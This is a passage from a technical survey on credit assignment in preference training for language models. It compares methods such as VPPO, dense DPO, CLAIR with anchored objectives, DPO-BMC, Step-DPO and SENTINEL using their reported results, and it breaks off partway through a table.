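In a group of four responses, one is correct and three fail after a sound first third. Each failed response has an average credit of 0.167, so the group's average is 0.375. Subtracting that average gives the correct response +0.625, the sound prefixes +0.125 and everything after the errors −0.375. If all four fail this way, GRPO provides no training signal because their rewards are equal, while VPPO still gives the prefixes +0.333 and the rest −0.167. When most responses succeed, the average can exceed 0.5, and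 the sound prefixes then get negative credit. A second version, for instruction-tuned models, raises that negative credit to zero.

Rewarding the whole prefix also taught the policy to break its work into many tiny steps, so that less of the text fell inside the step with the error. Liu and colleagues countered this by leaving the last part of the prefix, up to the length of the prompt, unrewarded. On a solution as short as the train response, that would remove the prefix reward altogether.

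VPPO averaged 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO on eight mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen3 models, with about 1.1 times the running time. Two other process-supervision methods, which combined step information into one score per response, did worse than GRPO on both base models. This suggests that the location of the error is useful even when step scores make a poor overall reward. The detector was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which finds the exact first error in only about 55% of faulty olympiad-level solutions on ProcessBench. VPPO evidently works despite many misplaced boundaries, perhaps because a boundary that is one step off still gives most tokens the right sign.

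Such mistakes matter more for an edited pair, because a wrong location can put the pair's only contrast on a segment that was fine. But VPPO's penalty is less precise, because it penalizes "180+90=270" as much as the wrong product, although most of the value had already been lost by then.

In the solution that uses minutes, VPPO would reward the conversion because it comes before the first false statement, but pivotal token search would train the policy to avoid it. If VPPO keeps more methods in use, the benefit should be largest when a model has many attempts at each problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model, VPPO's lead over GRPO on two years of competition problems grew from 1.4 points with one attempt to 6.6 with 128. The lead grew less for the other two models, and for one of them VPPO fell slightly behind GRPO at 8 and 16 attempts.

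## Correcting a segment and keeping the text after it

After finding the faulty segment, an editor has to write a replacement and decide what to do with the rest of the response. A strict splice keeps the rest word for word, as in the spliced train pair. In a light rewrite, the editor is told to change little but may edit any part of the response, including later text that needs repair, so the corrected train response might end in "180+80=260". Several well-known methods with "minimal" or "targeted" edits use light rewrites, so their results are weaker evidence about splicing than they first appear.

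### How people and models edit responses

Human editors often have to keep the text coherent as well as correct it. The guidelines for *Beemo* (2024), a collection of model responses that experts corrected, recommend changing 20% to 40% of a response. Editors fix facts, improve style and coherence, and then proofread the result, so they would probably notice a sentence that no longer fits. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) is closer to splicing because it fine-tunes a model to find problem spans, rewrite each one and put the rewrites back into the text.

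Annotators also edited responses for Meta's Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they first picked the better of two responses and could then improve it by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback to revise it. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one at the top. The developers seem to have cared more about getting a better top answer than about keeping the difference between responses small, because they also discarded pairs with similar responses.

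The Llama 3 developers encountered a form of the shared-token problem. Special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, occur in both responses of a pair, so DPO trains the model to make them both more and less likely. The developers suspected this was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. They left these tokens out of the DPO loss and added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. In a spliced pair, nearly all the tokens are shared, though the opposing gradients mostly cancel for tokens whose predictions the edit doesn't affect.

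### RLHF-V and its weighted loss

The corrections that Yu and colleagues collected for RLHF-V are closer to strict splices. They cover answers that Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model, gave to 1,400 prompts.

An average of 2.65 corrections per response reduces cancellation in the DPO loss, because only the text before the first correction is a shared prefix. If the corrections fall at random positions, the first comes about a quarter of the way through, so for most of the response, even identical words follow different text in the two versions.

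Yu and colleagues' training method, dense DPO, gives the corrected tokens more weight. Where DPO uses the log probability of a response, dense DPO uses a weighted average over its tokens:

$$S(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_t \in y_u} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected tokens, and $\gamma$ is 5. If 10 tokens in an 80-token response are corrected, $N$ is 70 + 5 × 10 = 120. The corrected tokens then carry 42% of the total weight, compared with 12.5% if all tokens counted equally.

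The unchanged tokens still account for the other 58%, so the suffix term remains. In the spliced train pair, dense DPO would weight the correction about five times as heavily as the inconsistent "90", but it would still train the policy to write that "90".

### What the RLHF-V results show

The headline result, a 34.8% relative fall in hallucination (statements that the picture doesn't support), covers only errors about objects. On a test of 146 questions and image descriptions that people checked by hand, the share of responses with such an error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with an error of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative drop of 26%.

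The ablation compares versions of the training on the same test. The figures are the percentages of responses with each type of error.

| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, no further training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Visual question answering only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Corrections, ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Corrections, dense DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

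The difference between 57.5% and 55.5% is three of the 146 responses. Dense DPO made position errors in six fewer responses than ordinary DPO and number errors in four more, while object errors stayed the same. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that the extra weight helps. In Yu and colleagues' formulas, ordinary DPO also sums log probabilities while dense DPO averages them, so the weights aren't the only difference between the two methods.

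The corrections matter more, but they don't account for the whole improvement. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of short questions about pictures with human answers. That step alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, half of the total fall. It mainly reduced number errors and didn't reduce object or position errors at all. The reduction in object errors therefore seems to come from the corrected pairs, under either version of DPO.

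Randomly cropping the training images had as large an effect as the weighting. Image-training pipelines often do this, but it can remove an object that the text mentions. Keeping the cropping raised the overall error rate to 59.6%, or six more responses with errors.

On a separate test of detailed descriptions, the share of object mentions that were false fell from 24.5% to 7.5%, so the policy did not merely learn to mention fewer things. However, GPT-4's ratings of the policy's detailed descriptions fell from 79.7 to 75.3, and the policy's complex-reasoning score fell from 97.7 to 91.6, so training may have made it somewhat worse in other ways.

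Yu and colleagues also compared their corrections with 2,200 pairs of whole responses that people had ranked for another project, LLaVA-RLHF. The model hallucinated about as often after training on 200 corrected responses as it did after training on the 2,200 ranked pairs. This is encouraging, but the two datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. A fairer test would have annotators rank two Muffin responses to each of the prompts used for corrections.

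When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model, the fine-tuned model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its responses with errors rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They suggest that it learned to include details it could not recognize reliably. Having the stronger model revise the policy's answer instead might avoid this, because the revision can stay within what the policy already describes.

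### CLAIR: revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on text in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* and called it Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, or CLAIR. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 Turbo then revises that answer under instructions to act as a teacher, "minimally improve a student's answer" and copy every part that needs no correction. The revision becomes the chosen response.

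In one example, the policy counts the Paris restaurants in a table. It first gives 2 out of 5, then gives the correct count, 3 out of 5, in its next point. Changing only the first number would have been a perfect strict splice, because the later text already agreed with the correction. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number but also added a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

Such additions seem to be common. On average, the two responses in a CLAIR pair share 43% of the tokens that appear in either one, compared with 39% for two independent answers from the policy. CLAIR pairs are therefore light rewrites, only slightly more similar by this measure than ordinary pairs.

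### Anchored objectives

A preference label shows that one response is better than another, but the better one may still be worse than what the policy usually writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that weaker models than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback. They proposed anchored preference optimization (APO), which lets the trainer decide whether the chosen response should become more or less likely. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, its two main losses are

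$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers the probability of the rejected one as two separate goals. It suits pairs in which the chosen response is better than the policy's usual output. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more. It suits pairs in which the chosen response is worse than the policy's usual output.

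At the start of training, APO-zero pushes in the same direction as DPO. DPO always pushes the chosen and rejected responses equally hard, but APO-zero pushes each in proportion to the slope of the sigmoid at its reward, which is 0.25 at zero and only 0.018 at −4. Once the rejected response's reward has fallen to −4, APO-zero barely pushes it down any further. The chosen response gets a push about 14 times as strong if its reward is still zero.

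Like DPO-Positive, APO-zero treats the chosen response as a single unit, so it would also raise the probability of the inconsistent last line in the spliced train pair.

### How CLAIR compares with other pairs

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained the policy on each with five objectives. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, the policy scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version.

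| How the pair was made | DPO, June | Best objective, June | DPO, August | Best objective, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge compares other models' answers | +1.10 | +2.70 (APO-down) | +4.30 | +4.80 (APO-down) |
| A judge compares two policy answers | +4.00 | +4.65 (APO-zero) | +5.20 | +5.35 (APO-zero) |
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the policy's answer (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 (APO-zero) | +5.05 | +5.95 (APO-zero) |
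| GPT-4 Turbo writes its own answer | −5.00 | +2.45 (imitation) | −3.10 | +5.05 (imitation) |

CLAIR scored highest on both the June and August versions, but only with APO-zero. With plain DPO, pairs of the policy's own answers did better than CLAIR, by a wide margin in June and a small one in August. These pairs also did better on AlpacaEval 2, where their best gain was 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero. The advantage of revision evidently depends on both the loss and the test.

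Each figure in the table also comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected by its score on the test itself, which inflates every method's score. Averages over the checkpoints are more reliable, and CLAIR still leads on those. Its average gain was 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August, compared with 1.60 and 3.06 for the best objective on the policy's own pairs.

In the last row, the most useful control, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the chosen text, yet DPO on those pairs made the policy worse. So the writer's strength can't explain CLAIR's results, and starting from the policy's own answer must matter. It could matter because the two responses differ in fewer irrelevant ways, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue, or because a revision of its own answer is easier for the policy to learn.

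About 60% of CLAIR's June lead over the policy's own pairs came from trivia questions. Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's own answers did better than CLAIR on the test's mathematics questions, which come from GSM8K and MATH, but there are only 38 of them, too few to show whether revision suits mathematics.

### DPO-BMC: edits with token weights

A more direct test would replace only the chosen response in existing pairs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. GPT-4 edits the rejected response as little as possible, using the original chosen response as a guide, and the edited version becomes the new chosen response. For mathematics, the prompt asks GPT-4 to change the fewest words needed to bring the solution into line with the correct answer. GPT-4 therefore has to repair later steps as well, which makes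 this a light rewrite. The instruction-following pairs also changed a good deal. Even in the closest sixth, the average edit distance was 0.45, where 0 means identical.

The second part of the method, called DPO-BMC, multiplies the log ratio of each changed token by a weight:

$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\ \delta\right)$$

Unchanged tokens have a weight of 1. The cap $\delta$ is between 2 and 3, so a changed token gets a weight between 2 and 4. Tokens to which the policy assigns a low probability get the highest weights. In the chosen response, these are the tokens the policy still has to learn. In the rejected response, Jiang and colleagues found that the policy usually assigns a low probability to the first token of a wrong span and higher probabilities to the rest. Their weights therefore penalize the first token most, on the grounds that the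 later tokens mostly follow from it.

With the mathematics setting of $\delta = 2.5$, the corrected "80" in the train pair has a probability of 0.7 and gets a weight of about 2.4, while the wrong "90" has a probability of 0.3 and gets a weight of 3.5. If the pair were a strict splice, the net push on the correction would rise from 1 to about 3.2, and the push on the inconsistent "90" in the last line would stay at 0.99.

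Jiang and colleagues tested the edits and the weights separately. The first two columns of results are average accuracies for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the last two are win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| DPO on original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
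| Weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| Edits only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Edits and weights | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 18.1 |

The edits helped more than the weights on the first three tests. On Arena-Hard, the edits alone did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, possibly because models trained on the edits wrote answers about a quarter shorter. The edits alone also did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 without its length adjustment, with a win rate of 14.4% compared with 14.8% for ordinary DPO. Training on edited pairs seems to have made the model's answers shorter but about as appealing, which is a benefit if training on the original pairs was making them wordy.

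Using Llama 3 70B as the editor instead of GPT-4 lowered the full method's scores by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. The direction of the edit mattered more than the strength of the editor. When GPT-4 worsened the chosen response to make a new rejected one, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 22.4% to 18.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because language models are bad at imitating natural mistakes. Another possible reason, based on the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, is that DPO tends to make the later text less likely when the rejected response is a damaged copy of a good one.

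Closer pairs were not always better either, probably because a small difference between two responses helps only if it matters. Jiang and colleagues sorted the original UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance and trained with DPO on each. The win rate was 7.7% for the closest group, 10.5% for the third, and 7.9% for the most distant. Editing improved the results for every group.

Jiang and colleagues mapped the implicit reward of each token in one held-out pair. The task was to give the first number when 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 are in descending order. DPO gave most tokens similar rewards, with a lower one for the wrong number "13". DPO-BMC gave higher rewards to "descending order" and penalized the wrong tokens more clearly. This is a single example, and DPO-BMC puts extra weight on changed tokens during training, which would be expected to make their rewards stand out. The map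 doesn't show that those tokens caused the answer to be right or wrong. Across the whole held-out set, the chosen response had the higher reward in 72.19% of pairs with DPO and only slightly more, 73.60%, with DPO-BMC.

### One marked span at a time

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* used an editing method between a splice and a light rewrite. Annotators marked 1,303 spans they disliked in 277 long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave their reasons. They spent 455 seconds on two responses when they marked spans, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose the better response. The same model then revised each answer one span at a time, from left to right. It could adjust the words around a span to keep the text coherent, but an automatic check discarded sequences in which a step changed several separate places.

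The model could therefore repair a neighbouring clause but not a distant one. A later sentence that depended on the old wording would stay the same until another step revised it, which would happen only if an annotator had marked it.

The study compared the resulting models by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. In 263 comparisons by people, the model trained on ordinary ranked pairs scored 1465. Training on pairs with only the first disliked span changed gave 1525, and training on pairs of an original and its full rewrite gave 1612. Using every step of every sequence as a pair gave 1634, or 1620 when the number of pairs was cut to the same 277. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but ranked pairs were clearly worse than the best method. The ranked-pair model was also trained with a different loss and without an initial round of imitation, though that round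 alone did not improve the model.

The gap between 1525 and 1620 is interesting because both datasets had 277 pairs with one revised span each. An automated judge made many more comparisons and found a larger gap. Pairs from later steps cover more kinds of fault. Their chosen responses also have fewer faults left, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

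Plain DPO on the step-by-step pairs sometimes made the model degenerate catastrophically. The study suggests that some intermediate versions may be worse than the ones before them because their style or goals are inconsistent, but did not measure this. On validation data, APO-down worked best for the edited pairs, whereas it lowered the June score with CLAIR. This difference makes sense if the chosen responses in the edited pairs were no better than the policy's own output. The policy had revised its own answers and then trained on the finished revisions, while CLAIR's revisions came from a stronger model.

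### Where the old text still fits

Whether a strict splice is sound depends on what the later text uses from the changed segment, so the same kind of writing can have both good and bad places to splice.

| Correction | Text that follows | Does it still fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "A red coat" becomes "a blue coat" | A sentence about a dog | Yes |
| "Two dogs" becomes "one dog" | "The larger one is asleep" | No |
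| A wrong birth year in a biography | A list of the person's books | Yes, unless it gives ages |
| A loop in a program that stops one item early | Code that uses the total | Usually |
| A function that now returns a list, not a number | Code that adds 1 to the result | No |
| A lemma in a proof becomes weaker | A step that needs the stronger version | No |
| A premise of an argument is reversed | The original conclusion | No |

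When a description consists of separate claims, it is often safe to correct one and keep the text after it. This is the best case for RLHF-V. Colours are among the safer corrections, but numbers made up 16.5% of the RLHF-V corrections and positions 20.3%, and later sentences can easily depend on either.

In code, a small bug fix can be a good splice because the rest of the program already assumes that the faulty part works. But changing what a function returns usually means changing every line that uses it. Code also has the advantage that running the edited program tests the retained lines as well as the changed ones. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) trains models to make small repairs by rewarding code that runs successfully and stays close to the original, and penalizing repairs that fail.

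Arithmetic, proofs and arguments tend to build each step on the last, so correcting one step and keeping the text after it will often create a contradiction. Two recent methods for reasoning avoid creating such text. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains on the replacement at the point of failure and leaves out the original text after it. *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026) gives a teacher model a correct solution and prompts it to make the smallest possible correction to a wrong one. The teacher only scores the tokens of the wrong solution, without writing a corrected version, and tokens that conflict with a minimal correction should get low probabilities.

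It is unclear how often real edits leave contradictions or broken references. Yu and colleagues, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues judge their edits mainly by the performance of the trained model. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset of human feedback and edits, a language model checked whether each edit addressed the feedback, but this doesn't establish whether the rest of the response still fits. Training failures don't show how common these errors are either, because they can have other causes. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that DPO diverged on one kind of edited record of an AI agent's work, but attributes this to the pairs pushing the model away from its usual distribution.

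The results for mathematics don't settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues' edits roughly doubled the gain from ordinary DPO in both mathematics and question answering. In mathematics, ordinary DPO raised accuracy by 0.7 points over imitation and the edits added another 0.8, compared with 2.3 and 2.1 in question answering. The smaller gain in mathematics therefore doesn't show that editing works worse for calculations. But GPT-4 was free to repair the later steps in those solutions, so the results don't isolate the effect of keeping the old endings. Measuring that effect would take two sets of solutions with the same corrected steps, one with the old endings and one with repaired endings.

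## Cutting at the error and generating a new continuation

When the text after an error depends on the error, an editor can keep the response up to the error, replace the faulty segment, discard the rest and have a model continue from the replacement. The regenerated train pair gets its ending this way, which avoids the contradiction in the spliced pair.

The policy can generate the replacement by trying again from the same prefix, or someone who knows what went wrong can supply it. Some methods then train on the whole new response, while others train only on the replaced segment and use the new suffix to test whether the replacement leads to a correct answer.

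### Retrying the first wrong step

*Step-DPO* builds its single-step pairs this way. The policy solves mathematics problems in numbered steps, and the trainer keeps the solutions with wrong final answers. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in each solution, and that step becomes the rejected one. The policy then writes several new continuations from the correct steps before the error, so nobody has to write a correction. The trainer keeps the continuations that reach the right answer and uses the first new step of one as the chosen step. A person or GPT-4 may have to check this step too, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step.

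In one example, the policy has to find the smallest positive number that differs from −2505 by a multiple of 12. The rejected step adds 12×210, which is one multiple of 12 too many, and miscalculates the sum as 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get the right answer, 3. Only the arithmetic in the rejected step was wrong, but the chosen step also uses a different method and is more than twice as long. The pair therefore also teaches the policy to divide instead of adding, and to explain more. Correcting only the numbers would have given a narrower contrast.

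With 5,000 training examples, Step-DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's score on MATH from 54.8% to 55.8%, while ordinary DPO raised it to 55.0%. The 72-billion-parameter version went from 61.7% to 64.1% with Step-DPO and to 62.5% with DPO. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the smaller model's result is weak evidence on its own, and the larger model's is stronger. Doubling the data to 10,000 pairs raised the larger model to 64.7% and left the smaller one at 55.8%. When GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps, the smaller model scored 55.1%.

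*GPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a pair can stop after one step. If the policy writes both versions of a step after the same prefix, and the preference between them depends on their advantages, DPO has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that imitates each step with a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. In the train example, the weaker policy writes the correct second step about 71% of the time, and the two versions have advantages of +0.25 and −0.60. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the value Step-DPO used for its smaller models, the weights are 1.87 and 0.22, and the best policy writes the correct step 95% of the time. The pair doesn't need the suffix because the step's credit already includes its effect, as with the redistributed rewards in RUDDER.

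Step-DPO's labels are cruder than this because they always mark the correct step as better than the wrong one, however little the error matters, without indicating how much better it is. Since the labels never vary, the loss also keeps falling as the probability of the correct step approaches 1.

### The steps that Step-DPO leaves out

*Full-Step-DPO* argues that training only on the first wrong step wastes the other steps, and that finding that step requires people or GPT-4. *CPL* (2024) concedes that preference pairs built around the first error may have more accurate labels, but argues that they cover too few possible lines of reasoning.

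Full-Step-DPO returns to pairs of complete solutions, and multiplies the gradient of each step by a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

Here $r_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a process reward model, and $\gamma$ controls how much the scores affect training. Training most strongly raises the probability of the highest-scoring steps in a chosen solution and most strongly lowers that of the lowest-scoring steps in a rejected one.

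The process reward model needs no step labels from people or from rollouts at each step. The trainer samples 32 solutions to each problem and labels every step by whether its solution reached the right answer. Even a correct step like "60×3=180" is labeled wrong if the solution later fails. Over many solutions, the best prediction of these labels is the chance of reaching the right answer from that prefix, so the model's scores estimate value.

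An ideal model of this kind would score the three lines of the failed train response 0.65, 0.05 and 0. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, as in the main experiments, the lines would get 27%, 36% and 37% of the weight. The last line gets slightly more weight than the line with the wrong multiplication because the score measures value, not the change in value. The weights are also nearly equal. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution.

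The table shows accuracy on MATH for four models that had already had training in mathematics.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO has the best score in every row, but the comparison with Step-DPO isn't quite fair. The Mistral and Llama models were trained on Step-DPO's published pairs, whose steps came from other models. On the two models that Step-DPO's developers had trained, the gaps are only 0.3 and 0.5 points.

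The fall of ordinary DPO to 20.0% on Qwen2 is also hard to interpret. Step-DPO started from the same model, and its DPO run improved the model slightly. The fall probably has more to do with the training settings or the choice of pairs than with DPO's inability to locate errors. Such similar weights are also unlikely to explain a difference of 35 points, though they may contribute something, since Full-Step-DPO found that an intermediate value of $\gamma$ worked best.

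### Replaying part of a conversation

One step may be too short for a conversation, where the benefit of a good move can take several turns to appear. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations in which two characters pursue private goals. GPT-4o rates each conversation from 0 to 10 for how well a character achieved its goal, and from −5 to 5 for the relationship between the two.

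The method starts from conversations in which the policy scored below 7 for its goal. GPT-4o picks a turn that mattered to the goal and could have gone better. The policy then generates five new continuations from that point, and the trainer keeps the best one if it beats the original on either rating. GPT-4o marks the segment of the new continuation that made the difference, beginning with the first changed turn. The trainer pairs this segment with one of the same number of turns from the original. Training covers only the policy's turns in these two segments.

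Errors are hard to define in conversation. Three of the researchers checked 40 of the turns GPT-4o chose and, on average, judged 27.3 of the choices correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2.0 wrong. They could usually tell that a choice was reasonable, but not whether it was the best.

Ma and colleagues compared segments of different lengths by the policy's goal score when it talks to a copy of itself. The score was 7.81 before this training.

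| Turns from the original (rejected) | Turns from the replay (chosen) | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Same number as the replay | Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
| All remaining | All remaining | 8.19 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Model collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Model collapsed |

Training on one turn helped little, and training on everything after the cut was worse than training on a few turns. This is fairly direct evidence that part of a new suffix can help training and the rest can hurt it. The advantage of letting GPT-4o choose the segment length over fixing it at three turns is less certain, since 89% of the segments it chose had three turns anyway and each score comes from a single test run.

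Training on the first turn alone wasn't enough. A plot of the training shows that DPO made the chosen version of that turn more likely relative to the rejected one but had almost no effect on later turns, so a single-step pair evidently can't be relied on to teach the turns that follow.

The two collapses occurred only when the rejected segment was longer than the chosen one. The cause may be that an extra rejected turn has no chosen turn to balance it, so DPO can keep lowering its probability without limit. Ma and colleagues derive a loss in which a normalizing constant, like the $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO, cancels only when both segments have the same number of turns. A failure to cancel is a less likely cause, because it would occur whichever segment was longer.

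Ma and colleagues also trained on whole conversations that the policy had replayed from the beginning. These replays had higher ratings than those that branched off partway, because the policy had more freedom to do well. But training on matched segments gave better results, averaging 5.63 over both ratings and three conversation partners, compared with 5.45 for the best whole-conversation method. Training on a relevant segment seems to have helped more than having a better example.

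Luck remains a problem because the partner's replies vary too. If the original and its five replays differed only by chance, one of the replays would score highest five times out of six. The original also had a low score, which makes an apparent improvement even more likely. Ma and colleagues could have reduced this noise by replaying each chosen turn several times.

Computer-use agents, which operate a machine through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, present a similar problem, because the trainer has to return the machine to its earlier state to try a different action after a mistake. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) runs tens of thousands of isolated test machines at once and turns failed runs into training data through error analysis and self-correction. A program checks the final state of the machine for each task, so success doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The 32-billion-parameter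 model completed 56.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work. Training also used a large new collection of tasks, so how much the corrections contributed is unclear. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method, CausalFlow, which intervenes on an agent's steps to find the ones that caused a failure and pairs each with a validated correction.

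### Choosing between sentences

When the segment itself is labeled, a replacement doesn't have to be judged by how the response ends. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach, called SENTINEL, to stop models from describing objects that aren't in a picture.

The policy, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description. A parser extracts the objects each candidate mentions, and two object detectors look for them in the picture. A sentence counts as hallucinated if it mentions an object that neither detector finds, and as clean if both detectors find every object it mentions. The trainer ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. A clean sentence and a hallucinated one that follow the same prefix form a single-step pair. The clean sentence then joins the prefix, and the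 process repeats until the description is complete.

About 4,000 pictures produced 8,600 pairs. After training, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.7% to 4.3%, and scores on general tests of visual question answering stayed level or rose slightly. The detectors check only whether objects exist, so the chosen sentence can still describe a dog as the wrong colour.

Peng and colleagues tried several variations on the training data. MM-Vet, in the last column, is a general test of conversation about images.

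| Training data | Pairs | Descriptions with a hallucinated object (%) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence returns to an object in the prefix | 8,600 | 4.3 | 32.6 |
| Half return to one, half don't | 10,000 | 4.8 | 32.0 |
| Chosen sentence mentions only new objects | 14,000 | 4.6 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4 rewrites both sentences | 8,600 | 4.8 | 31.3 |
| Whole descriptions | 8,600 | 10.1 | 31.7 |

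Peng and colleagues call the sentences in the first row context-coherent and conclude that they make better training data. The evidence for this is thin, because on a test of 300 descriptions the difference between 4.3% and 4.6% is about one description, although the sentences about new objects did need more pairs to reach a similar rate. "Coherent" also has a narrow meaning here. After a sentence about a dog, one about the dog's collar would count as coherent and one about a nearby tree would not, though neither contradicts the first. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the harm from a suffix that conflicts with an edit.

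For the rewritten pairs, GPT-4 was told to change the style of both sentences, keep their content and fit them to the prefix. These pairs kept nearly all of the reduction in hallucination but lost 1.3 points on MM-Vet, which cancels most of the improvement on that test. Peng and colleagues found that both rewritten sentences were much less likely under the policy than the originals, and that training separated the two sentences in a pair less well. They suggest that the rewriting blurred the one difference that mattered, whether an object was in the picture.

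The comparison with whole descriptions is the most relevant to credit assignment. The policy built each chosen description from clean sentences and each rejected one from hallucinated sentences, so the whole pairs contained many more hallucinations than the sentence pairs. Training on whole pairs still left more than twice as many descriptions with a hallucination as training on sentence pairs did. Sentence pairs share a prefix, which cancels in the loss, while two whole descriptions diverge from the start and soon differ in many ways unrelated to hallucination.

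The prefix still affects the trained model, even though training does not directly raise or lower the prefix's probability. When Peng and colleagues extended the prefix with hallucinated sentences instead of clean ones, 14.3% of the trained model's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 8.6% when they used the policy's most likely sentences, clean or not. Hallucinated prefixes may do worse because a preference pair that follows a false sentence trains the policy for a situation it should learn to avoid.

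Peng and colleagues list RLHF-V, which uses human corrections, at 12.2% after 1,400 corrected examples, while their own method was still at 39.0% after 2,000 pairs. This difference may not show that the corrections, which fix several errors per response, work better, because the two methods probably didn't start from the same model. The rate of false object mentions that Peng and colleagues list for RLHF-V, 7.5%, is the same as Yu and colleagues reported for their larger Muffin model.

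The same procedure suits subtitle translation because viewers can judge each line mostly by itself, although it has to fit the lines before it. In *From Utterance to Vividity*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample 15 translations of a line after the same prefix, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores them for vividness. They then pick one of the three best at random and add it to the prefix for the next line. The model's scores had rank correlations of at least 0.82 with those of human evaluators. Their method, adaptive local preference optimization, also gives each line its own weight in the loss.

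### When trying again doesn't help

Sampling again from the prefix works only if the policy sometimes writes a good step there. *InT* (intervention training) addresses problems where the policy almost never does. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, receives a problem, its own failed attempt and a reference solution. It checks the attempt against the reference, finds the first wrong step and proposes a single replacement step. The researchers discard any replacement that contains the final answer. The replacement is usually under 200 tokens, while a full attempt averages nearly 7,000.

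The corrections were tested on 334 olympiad-level problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model made new attempts from different starting points.

| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Mean success rate |
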